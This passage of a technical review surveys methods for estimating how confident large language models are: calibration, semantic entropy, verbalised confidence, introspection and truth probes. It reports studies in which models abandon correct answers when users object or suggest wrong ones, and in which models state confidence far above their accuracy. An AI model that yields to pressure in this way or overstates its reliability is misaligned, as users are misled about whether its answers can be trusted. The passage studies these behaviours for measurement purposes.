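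By contrast, an earlier paper, *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023), found that training on example instructions caused most of the harm to calibration and that reinforcement learning afterwards added little. The two results may be compatible, because the theory predicts calibration only on data like the model's training data, and the 2023 experiments found more harm when the example instructions were synthetic and poorly matched in distribution. A developer therefore can't assume that a model is calibrated just because it has had no reinforcement learning.

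Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite work showing that post-trained models are significantly more confident in an answer when the chat presents it as their own than when the user supplies it. This could distort P(True), for which a model is asked about its own answer.

Some of the damage to calibration is easy to repair. Kadavath and colleagues found that an Anthropic assistant trained with reinforcement learning looked badly calibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three evaluations. A higher temperature flattens the probabilities, so a split of 95% to 5% between two options becomes about 76% to 24%. The fix suggests that training had exaggerated the model's confidence but largely preserved its ranking of answers by likelihood. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) also improved the calibration of Llama and Olmo models after DPO, both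 by rescaling and, more effectively, by further training aimed at calibration. But Kadavath and colleagues warned that heavier reinforcement learning might do damage that a change of temperature can't undo, and their assistant is now several generations old.

### Semantic entropy

Semantic confidence uses only the size of the largest group of answers. *Semantic entropy*, introduced by Kuhn and colleagues, measures how widely the answers are spread across all the groups. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) developed it into a general test for *confabulations*, its term for wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next.

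One of their examples is the question "What is the target of Sotorasib?", about a cancer drug. The right answer is a mutant protein called KRAS G12C, but a model sometimes named a different mutant, G12D. The method has three steps, shown here with invented counts:

1. Ask the model the question ten times, with some randomness.
2. Put two replies in the same group if each implies the other. A language model, or a smaller program trained to detect implication, makes this judgment. Suppose six replies mean G12C, three mean G12D and one names an unrelated protein.
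3. Compute the entropy of the groups, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each group's share of the replies.

The result is

0.6 × 0.74 + 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.1 × 3.32 ≈ 1.30 bits

The entropy would be zero if all ten replies agreed, and log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, if they all had different meanings. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) divides the entropy by this maximum so that scores from different numbers of samples are comparable. The example would then score 0.39. Without the grouping step, ten different wordings of the right answer would score 3.32 bits, the same as ten unrelated guesses.

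This version uses only the number of replies in each group, so it doesn't need token probabilities. The standard version weights each group by the probabilities of its replies. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two performed similarly.

The standard version of semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 for detecting wrong answers across five question sets and six chat or instruction-tuned models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The questions covered trivia, general knowledge, biology, Google searches and simple maths. The averages were 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for entropy without grouping and 0.687 for a classifier trained on internal activations. P(True) improved as the models got larger, so the gap may be smaller for the best current models. All six models had been through post-training, so the results show that disagreement between replies can still rank answers usefully after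 such training.

However, an entropy of 1.30 bits is not the probability that the answer is right. The score also describes the whole set of replies rather than any one of them, as *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) points out. The user would see 1.30 bits whether their reply named G12C, G12D or the unrelated protein, and a system that withheld the reply because of that score would sometimes withhold a correct answer.

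### Cost and later variants

Semantic entropy typically needs 5 to 20 replies per question, and comparing them takes additional computation. Ten replies form 45 pairs, so checking every pair in both directions takes 90 judgments.

*Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) moves the repeated sampling to the training stage. The developer samples many answers once and trains an added component to predict the spread of their meanings from the question. In use, the system calculates entropy from that prediction with a formula, so it needs no extra answers, but its estimate now depends on the questions used in training.

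Other variants try to get more out of a few samples. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, found that the count-based version underestimates entropy because of the missing-mass problem: a small sample misses some of the meanings the model could produce. In the sotorasib example, one reply in ten has a meaning that appears only once, so Turing's method would estimate a 10% chance that the next reply will have a new meaning. McCabe and colleagues correct for the unseen share, which makes their entropy estimates more accurate. Their estimate of the total number of meanings also flagged wrong answers as well as, or better than, many methods that are more complicated.

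The grouping can also go wrong. Farquhar and colleagues asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and some replies said 1998 while others said 1 October 1998. The method put these in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as a confabulation. Li and Du (2026) point out in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* that strict grouping can depend on the order in which the program examines the replies. They let each reply belong partly to several groups and report more stable scores, especially with few samples.

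### When every sample repeats the same mistake

If all ten replies had named G12D, the entropy would have been zero and the semantic confidence 1. A method that relies only on disagreement cannot catch an error that the model repeats in every reply. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this, and their definition of confabulation excludes consistent errors that a model learns from false training data.

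TruthfulQA, a benchmark from 2021, pairs each question with a false answer that many people would give. OpenAI's example from GPT-4's results is "Can you teach an old dog new tricks?", where the proverb suggests the false answer. The base version of GPT-4 did only slightly better on the benchmark than GPT-3.5, despite large gains on ordinary exams. Its score improved a great deal after post-training, which also harmed its calibration on MMLU. Feedback from people can evidently correct some popular falsehoods while making the model's probabilities less reliable.

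Kadavath and colleagues found good calibration on TruthfulQA when their largest models could see the answer options. Nakkiran and colleagues expect a model to be miscalibrated on it when answering freely, because a set of misconceptions is not a fair sample of the training text. Both could be right, since a model that would repeat a proverb when answering freely may well divide its probability differently when the literal answer is listed beside it.

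Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how common consistent errors are on ordinary questions. They took each model's most likely answer, sampled 15 more, and called an error *self-consistent* if all 16 answers were wrong and meant the same thing. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than the smaller ones. The number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly with size, so they made up a larger share of the larger models' errors.

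They then tested whether several signals could tell each kind of error from correct answers. These are the average AUROCs over four models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and two question sets:

| Signal | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Token probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |

Semantic entropy drops from best to worst. Its score falls below 0.5 because self-consistent errors have almost no entropy while some correct answers have a little, so the errors look slightly safer. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* suggests that token probabilities could in principle catch a repeated error, since a model might express the same wrong meaning in every sample but assign each wording a low probability. Token probabilities rarely helped much in Tan and colleagues' tests.

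This casts doubt on whether the 2024 average of 0.790 applies to larger models. Farquhar and colleagues took their method's success as a sign that confabulations were a main type of error. If larger models mostly stop making arbitrary errors but still make consistent ones, measuring disagreement between answers will catch a smaller share of their mistakes.

Common misconceptions may explain only some consistent errors. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a consistent error. A falsehood widespread in web text should show up in both models more often than that, although the Llama model is much larger and would get more of the questions right anyway. Tan and colleagues leave the cause open. The overlap is small, so a second model from another developer can catch errors that the first always repeats, and adding signals from a second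 model improved detection in nearly all of their tests.

### Comparing a claim's probability under two descriptions

Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, propose a signal that needs no repeated answers and applies directly to a single claim. They place the claim after a prompt describing factual statements, then after one describing false statements, and compare the probabilities of its words:

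evidence = log P(claim | factual) − log P(claim | false)

Rare names and clumsy wording should lower both probabilities by similar amounts, so their effects should largely cancel out. The comparison therefore partly addresses the problem Holtzman and colleagues identified, in which a true statement scores badly because of its wording.

Srey and colleagues average the log-probabilities of a claim's tokens after a factual prompt and after a false one, and use the difference as evidence that the claim is true. They repeat the comparison with five pairs of prompts and convert the evidence into a number between 0 and 1 with the logistic function. If the average is −2.0 after the factual prompt and −2.4 after the false one, the evidence is 0.4 and the confidence is 0.60, assuming that true and false claims are equally common.

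The test used 48,680 short statements in eight languages, with base and post-trained versions of 12 models of up to 14 billion parameters. The method's average calibration error was 0.115, the lowest of the ten methods. Its AUROC was 0.689, slightly below the 0.694 of the best competitor, a version of P(True) that compares the probabilities of "True" and "False".

The average calibration error makes the contrast method look better than it is. A plain sequence probability, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, was better calibrated in six of the eight languages, and the contrast method had the lower average error because of Hindi and Thai. In those two languages its AUROC was only about 0.6 and its Brier score was close to 0.25, which is what a constant score of 0.5 would get. Most of its scores there were near the middle of the range, so they were well calibrated but not very informative. In English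 its scores were more informative, with an AUROC of 0.78, but its calibration error was 0.158.

The assumed share of true claims also matters. When Srey and colleagues varied the share of false statements from 10% to 90%, the calibration error rose to as much as 0.4. In the example above, if only one claim in ten were true, the same evidence would justify a confidence of 0.14 instead of 0.60. Using the correct share reduced the error to as little as 0.04, but someone checking a chatbot's output usually doesn't know what share of it is true.

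Unexpectedly, post-trained models in their chat format had a lower calibration error than base models (0.088 versus 0.140) but also a lower AUROC (0.652 versus 0.736). The lower AUROC reflects a worse ranking, which no rescaling can repair. Srey and colleagues did not test self-consistent errors separately. There is little reason to expect the method to catch a falsehood that a model has absorbed as fact, since the factual prompt would then make the false claim seem more probable.

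### What users of commercial models can measure

These signals need different kinds of access to the model. P(True) needs the probability of one output token. The contrast method needs more access, because the interface must return probabilities for text the user supplies. Count-based semantic entropy needs only the replies, if the interface allows some randomness.

Farquhar and colleagues used the count-based version on GPT-4 because OpenAI did not expose the model's output probabilities when they ran their experiments, though it had begun to do so by the time they published in 2024. Today Gemini 3.0 Pro, Claude and Astra return no token probabilities. Developers who run a model with downloadable weights can still compute every signal described here.

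The remaining method for the closed models is repeated questioning. A user can ask a question ten times and compare the replies, or approximate P(True) by asking repeatedly whether an answer is true and calculating the fraction of yes replies. But these models are post-trained assistants, for which agreement in nine replies out of ten can't be read as a 90% chance of being right.

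## Experiments that ask the model how sure it is

Asking the model directly for its confidence takes fewer requests than repeated questioning. Verbalised confidence needs only one or two, and it works through any text interface. But the model generates the number as text, like the rest of its reply. It could write "90%" because people often write such numbers after an answer, whether or not this answer is likely to be right.

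### Ways of asking

Experimenters can ask the model to state its confidence along with its answer, or they can show the model its answer in a second prompt and ask for the probability that it is correct. The scale may run from 0 to 1 or 0 to 100, or consist of labelled levels. On multiple-choice questions, the model can give a probability for every option. Models also express doubt in phrases such as "it is likely that", which experimenters then have to convert into numbers.

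*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) summarises the early work. In 2022, Lin, Hilton and Evans showed that a model could learn from extra training to express calibrated uncertainty in words. In 2023, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues found that even without such training, an assistant's stated confidence could be better calibrated than its token probabilities. This fits the evidence that post-training often damages token probabilities. But a broader evaluation by Xiong, Hu and colleagues in 2024 found that models were systematically overconfident, that prompt wording had large effects, and that no way of asking was best in every setting.

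### A small comparison on TriviaQA

In September 2026, Meyer and colleagues put 100 TriviaQA questions to DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model gave a short answer and its confidence in one reply. In a second request, the researchers asked for P(True), which here is a number the model writes rather than a token probability. They then asked each question again in three separate requests and calculated an agreement score, the share of these new answers that matched the original.

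The researchers then checked every answer marked wrong and dropped one disputed question, about the origin of French fries. That left 99 questions per model, of which DeepSeek got nine wrong and Sonnet eight. These are the AUROCs:

| Signal | DeepSeek Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated with the answer | 0.956 | 0.937 |
| P(True), requested afterwards | 0.920 | 0.959 |
| Agreement with three more answers | 0.765 | 0.790 |
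| Average of stated confidence and agreement | 0.973 | 0.926 |

Stated confidence was also well calibrated, with errors of 0.029 and 0.048. DeepSeek's P(True) was not well calibrated, averaging 0.776 although 90.9% of the answers were right.

These figures are very uncertain because each model made only eight or nine errors. DeepSeek made nine, so moving one from the bottom of the ranking to the top would lower its AUROC by 0.11. Averaging stated confidence with agreement seemed to help one model and hurt the other, but neither change was statistically reliable.

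Agreement did badly partly because the models repeated their mistakes. All three new answers matched the original for four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight. The test also put agreement at a disadvantage, because three samples allow only four possible scores and the program compared strings, whereas semantic entropy groups answers by meaning. More samples might have improved the ranking.

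Meyer and colleagues next kept the answers fixed and reworded the request for confidence. They asked either for the probability of being correct, on a scale from 0 to 100, or for the probability of being incorrect, which they subtracted from one. Compared with the original P(True), scores moved by 0.043 to 0.084 on average, and 4% to 9% of the 99 answers crossed a threshold of 0.8. A system that publishes only answers above that threshold would have treated those answers differently because of the prompt alone. Paraphrasing raised DeepSeek's AUROC from 0.920 to 0.944, while both new versions lowered Sonnet's. A developer who uses stated confidence should therefore set the threshold with the exact wording that the finished system will use.

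Grading errors also distorted the results. Grading against TriviaQA's answer key marked 14 of DeepSeek's original 100 answers wrong, but four of those were right. The matching program did not accept "Hazell" for "James Hazell", and the key listed ten Grand Slam titles for the tennis player Jimmy Connors instead of eight. Correcting the marks and dropping one disputed question raised measured accuracy from 86% to 90.9% for DeepSeek and from 88% to 91.9% for Sonnet. Such errors make models seem worse calibrated than they are, because a confident, correct answer marked wrong looks like overconfidence. The audit covered only answers marked wrong, so it would have missed any wrong answers that were accepted.

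### Larger tests

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 models from 2024 and 2025 stated an average confidence of 88% across six question sets but answered only 79% of the questions correctly. The researchers had registered their planned analyses in advance. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school entrance exam, which were hard for them, and underconfident on easier science and reading questions. People show the same pattern, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. It appears whenever confidence varies less than accuracy, because confidence is then too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones.

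Michael and colleagues wrote a test called LifeEval to vary only the difficulty of the question. The model is given a person's sex and current age, guesses their age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables supply the real probability. For guesses within one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the real probability was 9.6%.

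Five *reasoning models*, which write out long reasoning before they answer, had an average calibration error of 0.037 on LifeEval, compared with 0.150 for six chat models. The two groups' guesses were almost equally good, so the difference came from the confidence they stated. In Claude Haiku 3, a small chat model, overconfidence rose almost one for one with difficulty, which means its confidence hardly changed as questions got harder. Reasoning may help less with obscure facts. A model can estimate a chance of survival from general knowledge about lifespans, but it has no similar way to estimate how likely it is to have remembered a date correctly.

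Newer models still differ widely in calibration. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the "clean" condition and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared 15 models and one human tester. The two best models and the human had Brier scores of 0.102 to 0.105. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing among four options and always reporting 25%.

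A model can also rank its chances usefully while greatly overestimating them. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) asked a model for the probability that it could settle each of 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis. Its forecasts averaged 61.7%, but it settled only nine conjectures, or 10.3%. The forecasts still had an AUROC of 0.714. The model settled three of the eight conjectures it had given a probability in the 80s, and two of the 42 it had given one in the 50s. Rescaling the forecasts could correct the overconfidence, although nine successes are little data for fitting the correction.

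### Calibration on Humanity's Last Exam

The longest public record of stated confidence comes from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions on mathematics, science and the humanities. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe it in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Models must give a confidence from 0% to 100% with each answer. The calibration error is the root mean square of the gaps between confidence and accuracy in each bin (the square root of the average squared gap), so large gaps count for more than they do in ECE.

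The first four rows below come from that paper and cover models tested by 2025. The rest come from the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* page in late November 2026.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89 |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | 72 |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 |
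| Second place, November 2026 | 46.5% | 20 |
| First place, November 2026 | 54.8% | 39 |

Much of the improvement could have come from models answering more questions correctly, without any change in how they state confidence. A model that always reports 95% has a calibration error of 92 when it gets 3% of the questions right, and 40 when it gets 55% right. The leading model's error of 39 is about what it would get by reporting 94% every time.

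The second-place model is about as accurate as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, but its calibration error is 20 instead of 51. A root-mean-square error can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so this model's average confidence was at most about 67%. At least one leading model therefore expresses substantial doubt on questions it finds hard.

The choice of questions also inflated the early figures, because the benchmark's makers rejected those that leading models of the time could answer. Even a calibrated model will look overconfident on questions selected because it got them wrong. This affects GPT-4o and others of its generation more than later models.

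Errors in the answer key also contribute to the measured calibration error. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, checked all 2,500 questions. They accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and could not settle the remaining 689. Eight models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average on the verified version, and 30 to 40 points higher on items whose question or answer had been wrong. If the models' confidence stayed the same, the average gain would narrow the overall gap between confidence and accuracy by 7 to 10 points. That would explain some, but not most, of a calibration error of 40 or 50 points.

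### Whether the wording matches the model's own variability

Researchers can also compare a model's stated confidence with its behaviour instead of an answer key. The stated confidence is *faithful* if the doubt in the model's wording matches its internal uncertainty, measured for example by how much its answers vary when the question is repeated. A model that always names Sydney as Australia's capital and says it is certain is faithful but wrong, while one that names a different city each time and always claims to be certain is unfaithful.

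Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, measured this at each step of a model's written reasoning:

faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − internal confidence|

Another language model rated how decisive the wording was from 0 to 1, and its ratings agreed well with people's. The researchers estimated internal confidence in three ways. The first used token probabilities. The second combined these with the model's hidden states and carried the result from one reasoning step to the next. The third restarted the model ten times from the same point in its reasoning and counted how many continuations were consistent with the original step.

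Across seven models and five sets of reasoning problems, average faithfulness was generally between 0.64 and 0.78. A model can score higher than this without adjusting its wording at all. If decisiveness is always 0.7 and internal confidence is spread evenly between 0.4 and 1, the average score is 0.85. Correlations are more informative. Over whole reasoning traces, decisiveness had a correlation of 0.63 with the token-probability estimate but only 0.10 with consistency under repeated sampling, so the wording was a poor guide to whether the model would write the same thing again.

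Training Llama-3.1-8B on long examples of reasoning made its wording reflect its internal confidence less faithfully. On graduate-level science questions, faithfulness fell from 0.82 to 0.53. The model's decisiveness fell from 0.80 to 0.46, while the hidden-state estimate of its confidence rose slightly, from 0.84 to 0.89. Its text contained more hesitation and self-correction, but these did not reflect lower internal confidence.

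Prompting for more faithful wording hardly changed the average, although Liu and colleagues report that it helps models without reasoning training. Gani and colleagues tested only models with downloadable weights, most of them small, so the leading commercial models may behave differently.

### Confidence as readiness to commit

Stated confidence may partly track something other than correctness. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested whether it predicts the model's later decision to stand by an answer. A model first answered a question and rated its confidence, without being told that it would later choose whether to commit to the answer. A second prompt then showed it the answer and let it either commit, which would show the answer to a fictitious user, or abstain with "I don't know".

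Kumaran computed one AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones and another for separating answers the model committed to from those it withheld. Across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and confidence scale, covering eight models, stated confidence predicted whether the model would commit to an answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC. For token probabilities, the two AUROCs did not reliably differ.

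Noise alone could explain this gap. If stated confidence is a noisy estimate of correctness, and the model abstains whenever it falls below a cut-off, then confidence will predict abstention very well, because it determines abstention, but will predict correctness less well because of the noise. To test this, Kumaran took four models without reasoning and removed the part of stated confidence that their token probabilities could predict. With a labelled scale, the remainder still predicted abstention, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance, with a median of 0.49. Some of the stated confidence therefore appears to reflect readiness to commit to an answer and carry no information about whether the answer is correct.

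This conclusion assumes that token probabilities capture most of the model's evidence about its answer. That is reasonable for the multiple-choice questions in this part of the experiment, where token probabilities predicted correctness with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for stated confidence. It is less reasonable for reasoning models, whose uncertainty is spread over a long text. In four of seven comparisons on those models, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than token probabilities did. Every model also abstained more often on wrong answers than on right ones, so readiness to commit was not arbitrary.

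### When the user pushes back

A second chance to test commitment comes when a user questions an answer. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, followed several small open models through such conversations. The main experiment put 200 TriviaQA questions to Qwen2.5-7B, which got 59.5% right at first, and then varied the user's next message:

| User's next message | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost | Accuracy afterwards |
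|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | 0 | 5 | 57.0% |
| Objects without giving an answer | 12 | 71 | 30.0% |
| Objects and gives the right answer | 65 | 15 | 84.5% |
| Gives a wrong answer without objecting | 1 | 77 | 21.5% |

Objecting to the model's answer is a poor way to check it, since objections turned about six right answers wrong for each wrong one they corrected. The most important factor was whether the user supplied an answer, which the model often adopted whether it was right or wrong.

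Stated confidence did not follow these changes in accuracy. When the user objected and gave the right answer, accuracy rose by 25 percentage points, but average stated confidence fell by 0.15. Stated confidence also fell by 0.10 when the user merely asked again. P(True), measured from token probabilities, barely changed in either case, but fell by 0.26 when the user objected and gave a wrong answer. Only Qwen2.5-7B showed the fall in stated confidence, but the signals disagreed in other models too. Tran's results are exploratory, except for two preregistered replications about correcting errors.

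Letting the model abstain was also an imprecise remedy. Tran offered it that option on 81 questions that it had answered wrongly and still got wrong when asked once more. It abstained on 94% of them, but also on 62% of the questions where its answer had stayed correct.

### What the number measures

Tran argues that two measures cannot both estimate one underlying confidence if they respond to different messages and disagree about the same conversation. This raises the question of whether a model has such a confidence at all. In *On the Attribution of Confidence to Large Language Models* (2024), Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street hold that researchers who attribute *credences* (degrees of confidence in propositions) to models generally mean it literally. They consider it plausible that models have credences but find the evidence inconclusive. They also argue that even if models have credences,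 the methods in use may not measure them correctly.

Tran's results support that last doubt, but they don't show that there is nothing to measure, because one signal may measure confidence well even if another doesn't. P(True) had an AUROC of 0.852 on the first answers to a subset of 195 questions, before any pushback, while stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.564.

Researchers also dispute whether models can observe and report their own internal states. In *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel set two conditions for introspection. The report must depend on internal states in a way that nobody could reproduce from the input alone, and the model must represent something about its own processing, such as "I was guessing". They argue that accuracy alone does not prove the second condition, because a simple program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a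 number passes a limit could be accurate without monitoring itself in any richer sense.

Singh and colleagues then re-examined two kinds of experiment that others had taken as evidence of introspection. In one, models learn from examples to predict labels that researchers derived from the models' own activations. They found that simple classifiers with access only to the input did as well as the models or better. When they made the labels unrelated to the meaning of the input, the models' accuracy fell almost to what they would get by always choosing the more common label.

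In another type of experiment, researchers add the activation pattern for a concept to a model's internal state and ask whether the model notices. Anthropic's Claude models sometimes did. Singh and colleagues added trials that pushed the model towards a concept through the prompt alone. Four open models often reported these prompts as tampering with their activations, so they may have detected that something was unusual without detecting where it came from. Singh and colleagues could not run this test on the original Claude models.

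Defenders of introspection can reply that this standard is stricter than the one they set out to meet. Singh and colleagues concede that the researchers they criticise define introspection by what a model can do. Defenders can also cite a 2024 study by Binder and colleagues, in which models with extra training predicted their own behaviour better than other models with the same information could. Singh and colleagues accept that this shows privileged access, but point out that a model could make these predictions by simulating its own answer, without representing anything about its own processing.

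A confidence threshold can work even if the model does not introspect. If the wording of a question shows that it is obscure, the model can use that cue to report low confidence, and will often be right. But an outside classifier could then produce the same score from the question alone. Such a score would miss errors on questions that look easy, where information about the model's own processing would be most useful.

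## Experiments that read confidence from the model's internal activations

A language model's internal activations may contain evidence about truth that is missing from its output. In Alves and Vermeersch's comparison, a probe separated right answers from wrong ones better than any other method. But a probe can do well on its test questions by detecting something that is only correlated with truth, and several experiments have found probes that do this.

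### How to train a probe

A model processes text in layers. At each layer it represents every token as a list of activations, and the list for a late token can reflect everything that came before it. To train a truth probe, a researcher collects statements already marked true or false, runs each one through the model and saves the activations from one layer, usually for the last token. The model's own weights stay fixed. The simplest kind, a *linear probe*, then computes

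p = σ(w·h + b)

where h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and σ is the logistic function, which keeps p between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 for the true statements and close to 0 for the false ones. A layer with 4,096 activations gives the probe 4,097 numbers to adjust.

A probe with that much freedom can learn quirks of its training statements, so it needs to be tested on statements about another subject. For example, one that has only learned which country names tend to appear in true sentences about cities will fail on sentences about chemical elements.

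### The first truth probes

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) ran an early test of this kind in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. They assembled 6,084 sentences on six topics, mostly by filling in templates from tables of facts. They made false sentences by taking a value from the wrong row, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". They trained a classifier, a small neural network rather than a linear probe, on five topics and tested it on the sixth.

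With Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter model, the best layer gave an average accuracy of 83%, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy ranged from 92% on cities to 69% on chemical elements. With OPT, an older model of similar size, the best layer averaged 71%, while asking the model itself after showing it a few worked examples gave 54%.

The classifier did less well on 245 sentences that OPT had written. It called about 70% of them true, although only 49% were, and its accuracy was at most 64%. Azaria and Mitchell used 30% of these sentences to choose a better threshold, about 0.88 for the best layer, which raised accuracy on the rest to 71%. The scores therefore needed recalibration with labeled examples of the model's own writing.

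A year earlier, Burns, Ye and colleagues had proposed a way to train a probe without any labels. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, explain how it works. The researcher takes pairs such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat", and trains the probe to lower this penalty, averaged over all the pairs:

(1 − p₁ − p₂)² + min(p₁, p₂)²

The first term is zero when the two outputs add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second term keeps the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. Burns and colleagues reported accuracy that was often above 80% and slightly higher than that of the models' own answers.

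In 2023, Marks and Tegmark reported that linear probes could also separate true statements from false ones, which suggested that models have a "truth direction" in their activations. In a 2024 study summarised by Tran, Orgad and colleagues found that the signal was concentrated in the exact tokens of the answer. They also found that a model could encode the right answer while writing a wrong one, and that their probes transferred poorly between question sets.

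### Detecting "not" instead of truth

Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's classifier on a larger Llama model. It was 81–83% accurate on a set of scientific facts. On negated versions of some of those sentences, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 37–41%, worse than guessing. *Truth is Universal* (2024) points out that the original classifier had been trained only on affirmative statements. But when Levinstein and Herrmann added 550 negated sentences about companies to the training data, along with the affirmative versions of the test sentences, accuracy on the negated facts still reached only 53–60%.

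The method without labels did no better, with an accuracy between 50% and 57% on simple sentences and their negations. At the last layer, the probe gave affirmative sentences an average score of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, although only about half of each were true. The probe had learned to detect the word "not", which satisfies the training rule almost perfectly.

Levinstein and Herrmann argue that more data would not fully solve the problem. Researchers can only label statements whose truth they can establish, and for those statements, "true" may coincide with "true and commonly believed" or "true and easy to verify online". A probe that detected one of these other properties instead of truth would pass the same tests, but could fail on obscure or disputed claims, where readers most need help.

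They also argue that a probe's output may not be the model's own degree of confidence. Suppose a forecaster's uncle is always wrong about share prices. The forecaster can make good predictions by reversing his advice, but those predictions don't express the uncle's opinion. This matters more for finding out what a model believes than for filtering out false claims, because a probe can help with filtering even if it doesn't measure the model's confidence. The problem of coinciding properties affects both uses.

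### Recall and truth

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, report that probes often detect whether the model is recalling something it has stored about the subject, rather than whether its answer is true. They tested Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on 12,293 prompts asking for the father, mother, spouse or date of birth of people in Wikidata, a public database of facts.

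Cheang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of wrong answer. An *associated hallucination* is based on a real association. For example, a model may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" because Obama's name often appears near Chicago's. In an *unassociated hallucination*, the model has no information about the subject, as may be the case when it completes "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland".

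To sort the errors, the researchers stopped later tokens from attending to the person's name and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. An error counted as associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. Llama-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors.

Geva and colleagues had earlier traced correct recall through three stages. Early layers gather information about the named person, attention in the middle layers carries it to the position where the answer begins, and upper layers extract the requested attribute. Cheang and colleagues disrupted each stage in turn. The disruptions that most affected correct answers also affected associated errors, but had much weaker effects on unassociated ones. For attention, this pattern is partly true by definition, because they had used attention to sort the errors.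 But they found the same pattern when they corrupted the activations at the name or at the last token of the prompt, which they had not used for sorting.

If associated errors and correct answers come from the same process, a probe should have trouble telling them apart. These are the AUROCs for separating each kind of error from correct answers in Llama-3-8B:

| Signal | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
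|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe on the person's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Agreement among five replies | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Token probability | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Popularity of the person | 0.87 | 0.48 |

The last-token probe gave similar results for Mistral, at 0.92 and 0.63. Popularity is measured here by monthly views of the person's Wikipedia page. It can be computed without access to the model, and it detects unassociated errors almost as well as the probes do.

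An AUROC of 0.69 is better than chance, so the activations contain some information about truth beyond recall, but too little for a strict threshold. Associated errors are also more common for better-known subjects. They made up 14% of Llama's answers about the most popular people and 1% of those about the least popular. Among wrong answers alone, they made up about 29% for the most popular people and 1% for the least popular. People who mostly ask about famous subjects will therefore encounter more of the errors that probes miss.

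Training the model to refuse ran into the same difficulty. After Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to decline 1,000 questions that had produced unassociated errors, it declined 82% of new questions of that kind. It declined only 28% of questions that produced associated errors, about the same as the 29.5% it declined of questions it had been answering correctly. Training on associated errors instead raised the refusal rate for new questions of that kind to only 33%.

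The experiment covered four kinds of fact and two small models, so the exact figures may not apply to other kinds of fact or other models. But the pattern resembles Tan and colleagues' finding that errors a model repeats are much harder to detect than errors that vary.

Tran found that a probe's score can also track whether a model sticks to its answer, even when the answer is wrong. He trained a linear probe on Qwen2.5-7B's first answers to trivia questions and applied it unchanged to later turns of each conversation. When the user asked again and the model stayed wrong, the probe's score rose by an average of 0.32, even on questions outside its training data. When the user objected and proposed a wrong answer, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.65. The score rose less on repeated errors in Llama-3-8B, and the result did not hold up on four other models.

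### Familiar names and invented answers

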